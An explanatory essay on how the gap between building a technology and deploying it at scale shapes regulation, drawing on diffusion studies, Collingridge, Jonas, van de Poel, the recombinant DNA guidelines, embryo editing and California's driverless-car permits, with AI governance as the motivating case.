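# The gap between technologies that can be built and technologies deployed at scale, and why it matters for governing AI

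## Knowing how to build something and using it widely

A technology is feasible once someone has shown how to build it. It is deployed at scale when so many people use it, or so many copies run, that it affects a whole society. For most of modern history, years or decades separated these two points. Before an invention could spread, people had to find materials, build factories, raise money, train workers and get permits.

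Much regulation applies after a technology exists but before many people depend on it. Drug regulators require clinical trials before a company may sell a medicine, aviation authorities certify an aircraft type before it carries passengers, and nuclear regulators license a power station before it starts up.

With artificial intelligence (AI), the length of the interval between building a technology and using it widely has become a practical question. A developer can copy a trained model at little cost and offer it over the internet, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT went from a research preview to mass use within months. If the interval has almost disappeared, rules meant to apply during it will have to apply at another stage. But if organisations still need years to change how they work, regulators may have more time than the speed of release suggests. The ideas needed to judge between these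 views come from economists, philosophers and sociologists, most of whom were writing about other technologies, such as steamships, reactors and pesticides.

### The steps in between

Penicillin is a well-known example. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. In 1941 a team in Oxford gave the purified drug to a policeman with a severe infection. He began to recover, but the supply ran out and he died. The team knew how to make penicillin but could not make enough to treat one patient. There was not enough for the Allied armies until around 1944, after American companies had learned to grow the mould in large tanks.

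A technology usually passes through several steps between its first demonstration and wide use. Deployment, meaning putting a system to real work rather than building or testing it, covers the last three.

| Step | What it means | What usually slowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible technology | Someone has shown how to build it | Gaps in knowledge, rare materials, a shortage of specialists |
| Prototype | The builders have a working example to test | Purpose-made parts, and money for something that earns nothing yet |
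| Internal deployment | The developer uses the system for its own real work | Training operators and changing routines |
| Limited release | A restricted group outside the developer uses it | Trial permits, insurance, small production runs |
| Deployment at scale | Use is wide enough to affect a whole society | Factories, capital, distribution, licences, skilled users |

Not every technology goes through all five steps. A company that builds reactors has little use for one itself, so internal deployment hardly exists in that industry, while a software company may use its own product for months before anyone else does. Steps also overlap. *Society as a laboratory*, by the sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994), notes that the United States launched the space shuttle several times before anyone had confirmed that it was reliable enough for a crew, because full tests would have cost too much. The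 astronauts on those flights had ejector seats, which later crews did not have.

Safety concerns caused few of the delays in the right-hand column. A factory takes time to build whether or not its product is dangerous, so regulators had time to examine a new technology without having to ask for it. They could also enforce permit requirements fairly easily, since a reactor or a chemical plant is hard to hide.

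### How long adoption used to take

Economists call the spread of a technology's use through a population or economy diffusion, and some have measured how late it starts. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries over about two centuries. For each technology in each country, they estimated an adoption lag, the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival in that country. Records of first use are often missing, so they fitted a model to the later growth in use and inferred the arrival date from the shape of the curve.

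The average lag was 45 years. It was shorter for newer technologies, falling from more than a century for steam and motor ships to roughly fifteen years for personal computers and mobile phones.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, applied a similar method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They separated when a technology arrived in a country from how intensively the country used it afterward. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones on arrival dates for two centuries, but they have fallen further behind on intensity of use.

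The 45-year average is a poor estimate of how much time regulators once had. It covers many countries that were poor and far from the place of invention, and in the inventing country the lag could be close to zero. The lag also ends when a technology arrives, which may mean a few machines in one city, and Comin and Mestieri's result shows how far that can be from wide use. Both studies cover only technologies that eventually spread, so the averages leave out inventions that people built and then dropped.

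The figures do establish that lags were shortening long before chatbots, and that the lag before a technology arrived shortened the most. A technology can now be present almost everywhere within a few years while most people and firms make little use of it.

### The control dilemma

David Collingridge gave the classic account of why timing matters in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Van de Poel (2015) summarises his control dilemma in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. Early on, people can still shape a technology and its place in society, but they do not know what its social effects will be. Later, the effects may be clear, but the technology is often so entrenched that the bad ones are hard to undo. For example, residents of a city that has grown up around the car can see how cars affect it, but they would have to move homes, shops and jobs to change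 course.

The philosopher Hans Jonas had described the early half of this problem some years before, in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973). He observed that the knowledge needed to predict consequences lags behind the technical knowledge that gives people the power to act. He added that the effects of technology accumulate, so later generations act in circumstances that the first users never faced and for which past experience is a poor guide. He concluded that admitting ignorance had become part of the duty to know.

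The period between a working prototype and wide use is arguably the natural time to regulate. Before a prototype exists, a regulator has only a description to examine. After wide adoption, any restriction falls on people who have arranged their lives or businesses around the product. In between, regulators can test a working product, and stopping it causes comparatively little disruption. Two regulatory tools suit this period. A pre-deployment assessment is testing and review that the developer must finish before putting the system to use. A staged rollout gives the system to larger groups, or gives it more powers, in steps, with a review between steps.

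The two tools match two responses to the dilemma. One is to anticipate harm better, so that designers can avoid it from the start. Van de Poel counts several programmes as examples, including the studies of ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. He approves of the aim but doubts that anticipation can remove surprises. Anticipation can also draw attention to the wrong scenarios. His example is "grey goo", Eric Drexler's idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on the planet. Drexler later conceded that this was not very likely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

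The other response is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it. The idea has a long history outside technology policy. Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal" reform, tried out in a limited part of society, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom held that governments lack the information to plan comprehensively and must proceed in small steps. Collingridge later favored this approach too, and blamed its absence for a number of costly technical failures. Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote on technical risk, went further and argued that effort spent on preventing the risks people expect often reduces their ability to cope with the ones they do not.

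A weakness of gradual introduction is that each step has to be large enough, and last long enough, for the effects to show. A thousand cars do not show what a hundred million will do to cities, and a three-month trial will not detect a disease that takes twenty years to develop.

### Jonas on having a power and using it

All of this assumes that a society can have a technology and wait to use it widely. Jonas questioned that assumption in his 1982 essay "Technology as a Subject for Ethics". Šimek's *Etika techniky podle Hanse Jonase*, a Czech study from 2014, sets out the argument from the essay's German version.

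Jonas held that having an ability does not ordinarily oblige anyone to use it. A person who can speak, for example, may stay silent. But he thought that the technical abilities of a modern society, taken as a whole, are more like the ability to breathe, which has to be used. Such a society lives by constantly using its technical abilities, and the more its daily running depends on technology, the smaller the difference between being able to do something and having to do it.

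Jonas described older technology as a stock of tools and skills that served fairly constant human purposes. The great classical cultures, in his account, reached a level that satisfied them and largely stayed there. He saw modern technology as a process that never settles at such a level. It makes possible things that nobody had wanted before, people come to want them, and some become necessities that call for further invention. Commercial competition, population growth and states' desire for control and security also drive the process. He thought people could not give technology up, since it has made them too numerous to live without it.

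Jonas's argument led him to worry most about useful technologies. He pointed out that even peaceful nuclear reactors leave waste that will still burden people tens of thousands of years from now. A rule that prohibited bombs but allowed reactors would not prevent this harm, because it comes from ordinary, successful use rather than misuse.

The interval before wide use is sometimes more than a delay, so Jonas was not right about every technology. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but never started it, because voters narrowly rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum. West Germany spent years on a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar that never went into service. Researchers have also held back genetic engineering techniques that they knew how to apply. Nuclear weapons are a more doubtful example. No state has exploded one in war since 1945, but threatening retaliation is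 in a sense a way of using them, so Jonas could have counted deterrence as support for his view.

These cases count less against Jonas's actual claim, which was about a society's technical powers as a whole. Austria gave up one way of generating electricity but went on using electricity. Regulators, though, are usually concerned with a single technology, and the record shows that people can give one up. In both reactor cases, it helped that the plant was large, stood in one place, needed the state's permission and had substitutes. The comparison with breathing is more plausible for technologies that are cheap, easy to copy and useful to competitors.

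Jonas's own ethics also requires that restraint be possible. When a technology might end human life on Earth or damage human genetic integrity, he wanted the bad forecast to count for more than the good one, and he concluded that people must refuse some experiments they have the means to carry out. Such a ban would make no sense if people automatically used every power they had. Oliveira (2022), in *Para uma ethical turn da tecnologia*, emphasizes this side of Jonas in defending him against the French philosopher Gérard Lebrun, who had classed him as a technophobe. Jonas called for "voluntary brakes", which Oliveira interprets as limits that technology developers accept for themselves once they take responsibility for the consequences of their work. That reading fits poorly with another phrase of Jonas's that Oliveira quotes, about bringing the technological gallop under "extratechnological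 control". Jonas seems to have left open whether developers or someone outside should apply the brake.

### Learning about risks by using the technology

Even if a society holds a technology back for testing, the tests may not reveal everything it wants to know. Krohn and Weyer argue that certain risks appear only when people use a technology under real conditions, which makes society itself the laboratory.

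Laboratory scientists are free to make mistakes, on the assumption that an experiment's effects will stay inside the laboratory, be small, or be possible to reverse or interrupt. Their results also depend on conditions that hold only in the laboratory. A scientist does not revise a theory because the power failed, but the designer of a power station has to account for power failures. When untested knowledge is put to use, its errors harm people outside science.

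In nuclear safety, engineers develop theories of how accidents happen in order to prevent them, but only accidents can fully test those theories. A major American study of reactor safety in 1974 did not consider that a fire in cable insulation could start a serious accident. In 1975, someone using a candle to look for leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant. When engineers then ran new tests of electrical safety systems with such a fire in mind, they found unexpected faults in almost all American reactors.

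Weapons are a second example, because nobody can fully rehearse a battle. Aegis, a computerised air-defence system on US Navy ships, missed six of 16 targets in its first demonstration. During fighting with Libya in 1986, crews discovered that the software could not identify missiles Libya had bought from Western countries, because its designers had prepared it for Soviet ones. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, but the combat centre had reported it descending. Investigators blamed human error. Krohn and Weyer argue that a badly designed interface between crew and machine is also a human error, made by designers who lacked good data on how crews behave in combat.

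The effects of chemicals appear more slowly. In 1948, when farmers were just beginning to use the insecticide DDT, the American Medical Association warned that its chronic effects were "entirely unexplored". Scientists later found that DDT collected in body fat, passed from mothers to newborns, and built up in soil and groundwater, and that some insects became resistant to it. These effects arise when a substance interacts with a large and varied environment over many years. Researchers can study parts of this interaction in a laboratory, but they may not know what to look for or how long to wait.

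DDT supports the claim best. The gap in the Aegis software is weaker evidence, because a longer list of missiles would have closed it without a battle. Dioxin, a poisonous by-product of some weedkillers, is weaker still. Workers at two chemical companies fell ill with a severe skin disease in 1949, and a Hamburg scientist traced it to dioxin. By 1957 the German firm Boehringer had found a cleaner process and written to every manufacturer in the world about it. At the American company Dow, the letter was "filed and forgotten". Production by the old method grew, customers began to fall ill, and US forces sprayed a contaminated mixture over Vietnam for most of the 1960s. Ignorance may have made the first illnesses unavoidable, but much of the later harm came after manufacturers had been warned and could have used the cleaner process.

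Krohn and Weyer accept that some of their cases involve irresponsible or even criminal conduct, but argue that the dilemma would remain if everyone obeyed the law. That seems right for slow and cumulative effects, but it doesn't excuse a company that could have learned of a danger from letters it had received.

### When such an experiment is acceptable

Van de Poel accepts the picture of society as a laboratory and asks what would make the experiment fair. He counts a technology as experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in one respect and not in another. People have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, but that is very little experience for judging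 how to store the waste for 10,000 years.

Van de Poel thinks informed consent, medicine's established safeguard for experiments on people, transfers badly to technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect. Many of the risks are collective, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, so requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. It is also impossible to inform people of risks that are still unknown.

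He went back instead to the broader principles behind medical ethics. He sorted the articles of three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule) under these principles, and then adapted the results to technology. The outcome is a set of sixteen conditions:

- On avoiding harm: there is no other reasonable way left to learn about the risks and benefits; someone monitors the effects, with due care for privacy; those in charge are able and willing to change or stop the experiment; they contain risks as far as is reasonable; they scale up deliberately, to prevent large-scale harm and to learn more; they keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society in; and the experiment does not weaken society's ability to recover from surprises.
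- On doing good: it is reasonable to expect some social benefit, and it is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring, adapting and stopping the experiment.
- On respecting autonomy: the people affected receive information, a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment, and those affected can influence it and can withdraw from it.
- On justice: vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, or get extra protection or a particular benefit; hazards and benefits fall fairly; and any harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated.

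The first condition in effect requires assessment before deployment, and the one on scaling up describes a staged rollout. Approval by a democratic body replaces individual consent, and the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it are meant to protect minorities from the majority. Van de Poel deliberately asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because showing that benefits outweigh risks would require figures that don't exist for an experimental technology. He also warns against using the conditions as a checklist. Each is binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to revise them with experience.

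A serious objection to the whole approach is that introducing a technology into society is not an experiment in the scientific sense. A laboratory scientist stands outside the thing under study, decides what it consists of, sets the conditions, changes one factor at a time and can end the trial. A railway or an electricity grid includes its operators, customers, insurers and laws as well as its machinery, and nobody stands outside all of that. Operators may go on strike or depart from their instructions for good reasons. Companies and officials redesign parts of the system while it runs, which makes it unclear what the experiment is testing. Stopping the experiment may not restore what was there before, and unexpected behaviour can make it impossible to stop, as happened with the reactor test that led to the Chernobyl disaster.

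Van de Poel's framework addresses part of this problem. He says that such experiments have no single experimenter, so he asks for a clear division of responsibilities. Krohn and Weyer also concede that scientists lose some or all of their control over conditions outside the laboratory. But naming the person responsible for stopping a technology does not give that person the power to stop it. A city that has licensed one company to run a few hundred experimental vehicles can take them off the road the same day by suspending the licence. Once thousands of strangers have copied a published computer program, however, a regulator can monitor the results and assign responsibility for them but has no way to end the trial.

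## Genetic engineering, resumed in stages and withheld from embryos

Two cases in genetic engineering are a good test of the claim that people end up using whatever they can build. In 1974, soon after biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, they stopped some of their experiments. They resumed them over several years, under rules that loosened as evidence came in. In 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of children whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. Governments and clinics still withhold the procedure from general use.

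### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In a typical experiment, a researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA), inserts DNA from another organism and puts the loop back into a bacterial cell. The cell copies the foreign DNA each time it divides and may also make the protein it encodes. Researchers first reported the technique in 1972. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, pointed out that the added DNA usually comes to less than a thousandth of what the bacterium already has, so the resulting cells were not an even mix of two organisms.

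Biologists worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. They usually inserted DNA into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and they could do the work in an ordinary city laboratory. In 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risk. The Academy appointed a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, and in July 1974 its members published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. Compliance was voluntary, but even the drug company Eli Lilly stopped its work, according to *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983) by Irving Johnson, a vice president of research at the company.

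About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they agreed most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. These would match the estimated risk of each experiment, starting strict and changing as knowledge improved. Participants set aside a few experiments as too dangerous for any existing laboratory, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They also admitted that nobody had good data on whether laboratory bacteria could survive outdoors, or on whether added DNA would help or hinder them.

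### Matching containment to risk

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than Asilomar's, as NIH (1976) said when it announced them, and scientists who broke them could lose their NIH funding.

Each permitted experiment had to meet two requirements. The first was physical containment, meaning the design of the laboratory and the way people worked in it. It had four levels:

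| Level | Laboratory and working practice |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary microbiology laboratory, like those in hospitals, with work on open benches |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments, and safety cabinets for steps that throw off fine droplets |
| P3 | Controlled entry, air that flows inward, and safety cabinets for all work in open vessels |
| P4 | An isolated building or area with airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, and airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves |

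The second was biological containment, the use of microbes that would probably die outside the laboratory. The standard host was K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut. Using it with approved plasmids or viruses counted as level EK1. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium further, for example by making it dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature and sensitive to sunlight and bile. A draft of the rules, the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to maintain the inserted DNA under natural conditions. For EK3, independent tests in animals and other relevant environments had to confirm that an EK2 system confined the DNA as well as the laboratory results suggested.

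Experiments that seemed riskier needed higher levels of protection. Work with primate DNA needed more than work with frog DNA, because primate DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Berg and colleagues had suggested that a laboratory using a safer bacterium might need less physical protection, which gave researchers a reason to develop safer bacteria.

NIH also banned six kinds of experiment. Two of these bans hindered the move from research to practical use, because researchers could not release recombinant organisms into the environment or grow more than ten litres of a culture that made a harmful product.

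Some advisers doubted that containment was enough. In comments on the draft, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer argued that engineered microbes would escape, and that people could not end the problem by halting production, as they could with DDT. The ethicist Daniel Callahan thought the benefit of the doubt should go to the "worriers", though he found the proposed rules reasonable.

NIH conceded that its confidence rested mainly on scientists' judgment. NIH issued the rules before finishing its environmental review, although environmental law assumes the review comes first. In the draft review, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), it explained that waiting would have left laboratories working for months under weaker rules.

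The guidelines bound researchers funded by NIH, and later those funded by other federal agencies, but not private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily. Talbot reported that 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983.

### How the rules loosened

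The first important evidence came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. In theory, escaped bacteria would also die out, because carrying a useless foreign gene tends to slow a bacterium's growth. NIH had calculated that a strain growing 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival would shrink from 90 percent of a population to one cell in a million in a little over 200 generations, or about eight days if the natural strain divides every hour.

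In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least risky ones. It also created a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH published the proposal for comment at least 30 days before an open meeting. An advisory committee voted on it, and an NIH official decided. NIH then revised the rules about every three months.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that NIH relaxed the requirements for many experiments with the *E. coli* strain K-12 in January 1980 and exempted work with the strain in July 1981. About 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12. In April 1981, the advisory committee began discussing a proposal from two scientists to make the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982, it voted 17 to 3 for a rival plan that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

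In January 1980 some opponents of the relaxation wrote to the US health secretary about experiments in which recombinant DNA had survived for four days in sewage and in the human gut. But survival is only one of several things that must happen before an escaped microbe harms anyone. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot, an NIH official, reported no demonstrated hazard. The years after NIH lifted most of the restrictions are better evidence that the original estimates of risk were too high, because in the earlier years the precautions might have prevented accidents.

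### From ten litres to insulin

The ten-litre limit mattered little to university researchers but kept the technique out of factories. Irving Johnson wrote that the limit was set at roughly the largest volume a laboratory could handle with ordinary centrifuges. He also wrote that nobody had suggested a larger culture of a safe organism was riskier, which does not quite match Berg and colleagues' 1975 statement that large-scale experiments "would seem to be riskier" than the same work on a small scale.

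Human insulin was the first test of the limit. Diabetic patients at the time used insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, and Lilly feared a shortage. On 24 August 1978, scientists at the start-up Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre in California obtained about 20 nanograms of human insulin from bacterial proteins, less than a ten-thousandth of a typical patient's daily dose. A year later, repeated ten-litre batches had yielded only a few milligrams.

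Lilly asked for an exception in June 1979, and NIH allowed 150-litre vessels that October. In 1980 it allowed 2,000 litres, after its officials and advisers visited the plant to see how the company would contain the bacteria. *Research, Development, Production, and Safety of Biosynthetic Human Insulin*, a 1993 paper by the Lilly scientists Chance and Frank, lists the later steps. The first volunteers received the insulin in London in July 1980, Lilly completed its first 40,000-litre fermentation a year later, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the product on 28 October 1982.

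Getting from the first trace to an approved medicine took a little over four years, which was faster than most people had expected in 1975. The safety review probably didn't delay Lilly much, since each decision took only months and the company still had to raise yields, purify the product and run clinical trials. The review worked even though the law did not require Lilly to take part. The company had good reasons to cooperate, because Congress had been considering compulsory rules and the public was uneasy.

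### Release into the open

NIH took longer to allow releases into the environment. In 1978 its director gained the power to make exceptions to the six bans, and by 1983 NIH had approved a field test by scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. They had removed a gene from bacteria that live on leaves. Unaltered, these bacteria make a protein around which ice crystals form, and the team hoped the altered strain would crowd out the normal bacteria and protect potato plants from frost.

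The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued, and in May 1984 a federal court halted the test. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, Judge Sirica (1984) said he was not competent to judge the science and ruled on procedure. NIH's environmental review of its original guidelines had not examined releases, because the guidelines banned them. NIH later gained the power to lift the ban, and it approved this test without an environmental assessment. In February 1985 an appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Wright (1985), upheld the halt but lifted a broader order that had stopped NIH from approving any such releases.

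Meanwhile, the company Advanced Genetic Sciences had developed similar bacteria for strawberries. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved a small trial in November 1985. EPA (1985) said the company's data showed that the altered bacteria did not cause plant disease, would have no competitive advantage over natural bacteria outside the plot, and would drift away only in very small numbers. The permit covered 2,400 plants on a fifth of an acre, surrounded by a 15-metre strip of bare soil, with sampling for at least a year.

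Lawsuits and local opposition delayed the trial again, and the company made matters worse by injecting the bacteria into trees on its roof before it had permission. It finally sprayed the strawberries on 24 April 1987, and the Berkeley team planted its treated potatoes five days later. In *Testing The Future*, Baskin (1987), who watched both events, called the spraying the first authorised release of an engineered microbe. Researchers had already planted a few engineered crops with little publicity.

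Baskin's report gives reason to doubt that the scrutiny matched the risk. While the engineered strains waited, both groups tested frost-protecting bacteria made with chemicals or radiation, a cruder and largely unregulated method. Advanced Genetic Sciences also sold the natural ice-forming bacteria to ski resorts for making snow. Another firm, Mycogen, avoided the delays by killing its engineered bacteria before spraying them. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* that Advanced Genetic Sciences was quietly running a second trial by the following spring. The company's frost product never reached the market.

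### Criticisms of Asilomar

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, treats the scientists' self-policing at Asilomar as a small part of a longer public process. Nearly everyone at the meeting was a life scientist, and the essay disputes the common claim that Asilomar proves scientists can govern dangerous research themselves.

Its main example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1976 the city paused recombinant DNA research at the two highest containment levels and appointed a citizens' board, which included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about the subject beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research, with some rules that went beyond NIH's. The city council agreed in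 February 1977, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Local regulation evidently did not drive the industry away, though the presence of the two universities makes it hard to credit the ordinance with attracting it.

Irving Johnson had a different objection to the guest list. He thought the meeting's rules were needlessly strict because it had too few specialists in infectious disease and industrial fermentation. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but later relaxations of the rules support his view on E. coli K-12.

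The organisers also kept the agenda narrow, concentrating on laboratory accidents and leaving aside biological weapons and the alteration of human beings. NIH acknowledged in 1976 that the discussion had dealt with safety, and wrote that changing heritable human traits would need broad debate in many forums. The narrow focus was practical because researchers can test whether a bacterium survives outside a laboratory, while no experiment can settle whether parents should choose their children's genes. But it left that harder question for later, when the technique would be easier to use.

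### Editing embryos

By the 2010s researchers had CRISPR, a cheap method for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Doctors can use it to treat a patient's blood cells, for example, and the change ends with that patient. If they edit an embryo, the change can reach every cell of the future person, including eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations, which is why this is called heritable genome editing.

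In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, because people who inherit a certain broken version of it resist most forms of HIV. The fathers had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to prevent them from passing it on.

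He showed that a small team could get past the existing safeguards. The team needed a fertility clinic, willing couples, standard laboratory supplies and, as a Chinese court later found, forged ethics papers. But he could not control the result. He did not reproduce the naturally occurring protective version of the gene, one twin kept a working copy, and the data suggested that the edits differed between cells. He also failed to start a practice that others would follow. His university dismissed him, and the court sentenced him to three years in prison.

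Safety problems and weak demand, as well as law, hold back embryo editing. Editing can cause unintended changes, including the loss of large pieces of DNA, and doctors cannot check every cell of an embryo without destroying it. Showing that the method is safe would require following the resulting children for decades. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose one without it, so few need editing.

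Legal barriers are widespread but vary between countries. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant documents prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice. China made it a crime in 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison, and British law also forbids it. The United States has no federal criminal ban. Instead, since 2015 Congress has used the annual law that funds the FDA to stop the agency from considering any application for a trial, and no such trial can lawfully take place without going through the FDA.

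This arrangement leaves private laboratory research on embryos legal in much of the United States, and several companies entered the field in 2025. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio said they wanted to make heritable editing possible. A third company, Preventive, raised about $30 million and said it would first find out whether the method could be made safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. In the same year, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. The bans still in force in 2026 make an open clinical service difficult, but a company would need only one cooperative clinic in a permissive country to begin.

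### Does everything that can be built get used?

Some versions of the idea that technology cannot be stopped are stronger than others. In his "technological completion conjecture" of 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology allows. Heritable editing is consistent with this, since someone has already done it. The lack of wide use since 2018 does not fit the stronger claim that wide use also follows, but too few years have passed to show that it never will.

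Writers on AI have collected other cases. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is, partly because abandoned projects leave fewer traces than finished ones. For example, more states have explored building nuclear weapons and given up than possess them today. The research group AI Impacts has a project on "resisted technological temptations", meaning technologies that people held back from despite their substantial value. Its cases include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The group's founder, Katja Grace, added human cloning and vaccines against strep A bacteria, which US regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s.

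One could object that in many of these examples people gave up little or only waited. A country under an ally's nuclear protection may not need its own bomb. High costs, as well as public fear, stopped many reactors. Researchers did not begin infecting volunteers with the Covid-19 virus until 2021, when vaccines were already in use. The same objection applies to embryo editing, because it is still unsafe and few couples need it. If it became reliable and parents wanted it for other traits, continued restraint would be much stronger evidence.

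The objection is weakest against the vaccine cases, which also show that restraint can do harm. Strep A infections kill hundreds of thousands of people a year, so a vaccine would have had great value, and a trial that ended in 2021 could not make up for the months that an earlier one might have saved in 2020.

A pause of a few years may be all a regulator needs, even if it matters little to whether a technology ever spreads. The recombinant DNA moratorium and the rules that followed lasted long enough for scientists to test K-12 and for Lilly to show that it could run large vessels safely, and they did not prevent the technology from being used to make insulin.

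Competition may explain much of the difference between the two cases. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that military and economic rivalry narrows people's choices, because groups that refuse a useful technology tend to lose to groups that adopt it. A company that fell behind on insulin could lose a market within a few years. A country that refuses embryo editing faces little of this pressure, because its rivals would wait a generation for any advantage and each edited child requires a separate pregnancy.

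## Driverless cars and separate permits for testing and service

Driverless cars took years to go from the first convincing demonstrations to regular service. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars took a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. The project, now a company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 American metropolitan areas where Waymo was operating by October 2026.

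Much of the delay came from difficult engineering. Regulation shaped the rest, above all in California, where a company needs one permit to test its cars and others to put them into service. Public authorities, as well as the developer, therefore decide when the rollout moves to its next stage.

### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousines, decides whether a company may carry passengers in self-driving cars.

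| Step | What the company may do | What it must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver (DMV) | Run its cars on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel | Proof that it can pay $5 million in damages, and training for its test drivers |
| Driverless testing (DMV) | Run the cars with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 miles of self-driving with a safety driver, a safety case, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
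| Deployment (DMV) | Offer the cars to the public or use them commercially | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, a safety case, and a year's records of collisions, hard braking and stranded cars |
| Driverless service for fares (CPUC) | Charge passengers | A DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan |

A separate pilot permit lets companies carry passengers in test cars but not charge for the rides, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

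A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover hardware and software failures, hazards that arise even when everything works as intended, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company also specifies the roads and conditions it designed the car for, and certifies that the car cannot drive itself outside them. To add a new area, the company must drive another 25,000 test miles and update the safety case. The DMV issues a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

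The passenger safety plan covers problems that a human driver would otherwise handle. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists what the plan must explain, including how passengers will find the right car, reach staff during the ride and get help if someone outside is hostile.

Before it introduced the mileage minimums, the DMV asked for a summary of a company's testing without setting a distance. It proposed the minimums in April 2025, held a public hearing that June and revised its draft twice before adopting the rules on 28 April 2026. Police had also lacked a way to cite a car with no driver, so officers in San Bruno could not issue a ticket when they stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn in September 2025. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company, which must inform the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer reports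 a danger.

The new rules also opened the state to driverless heavy trucks, which must complete 500,000 test miles at each stage. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), after deployment, emergency officials can order a fleet to leave an area within two minutes, and the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, territory or speed, or the weather in which it operates. The CPUC's separate requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

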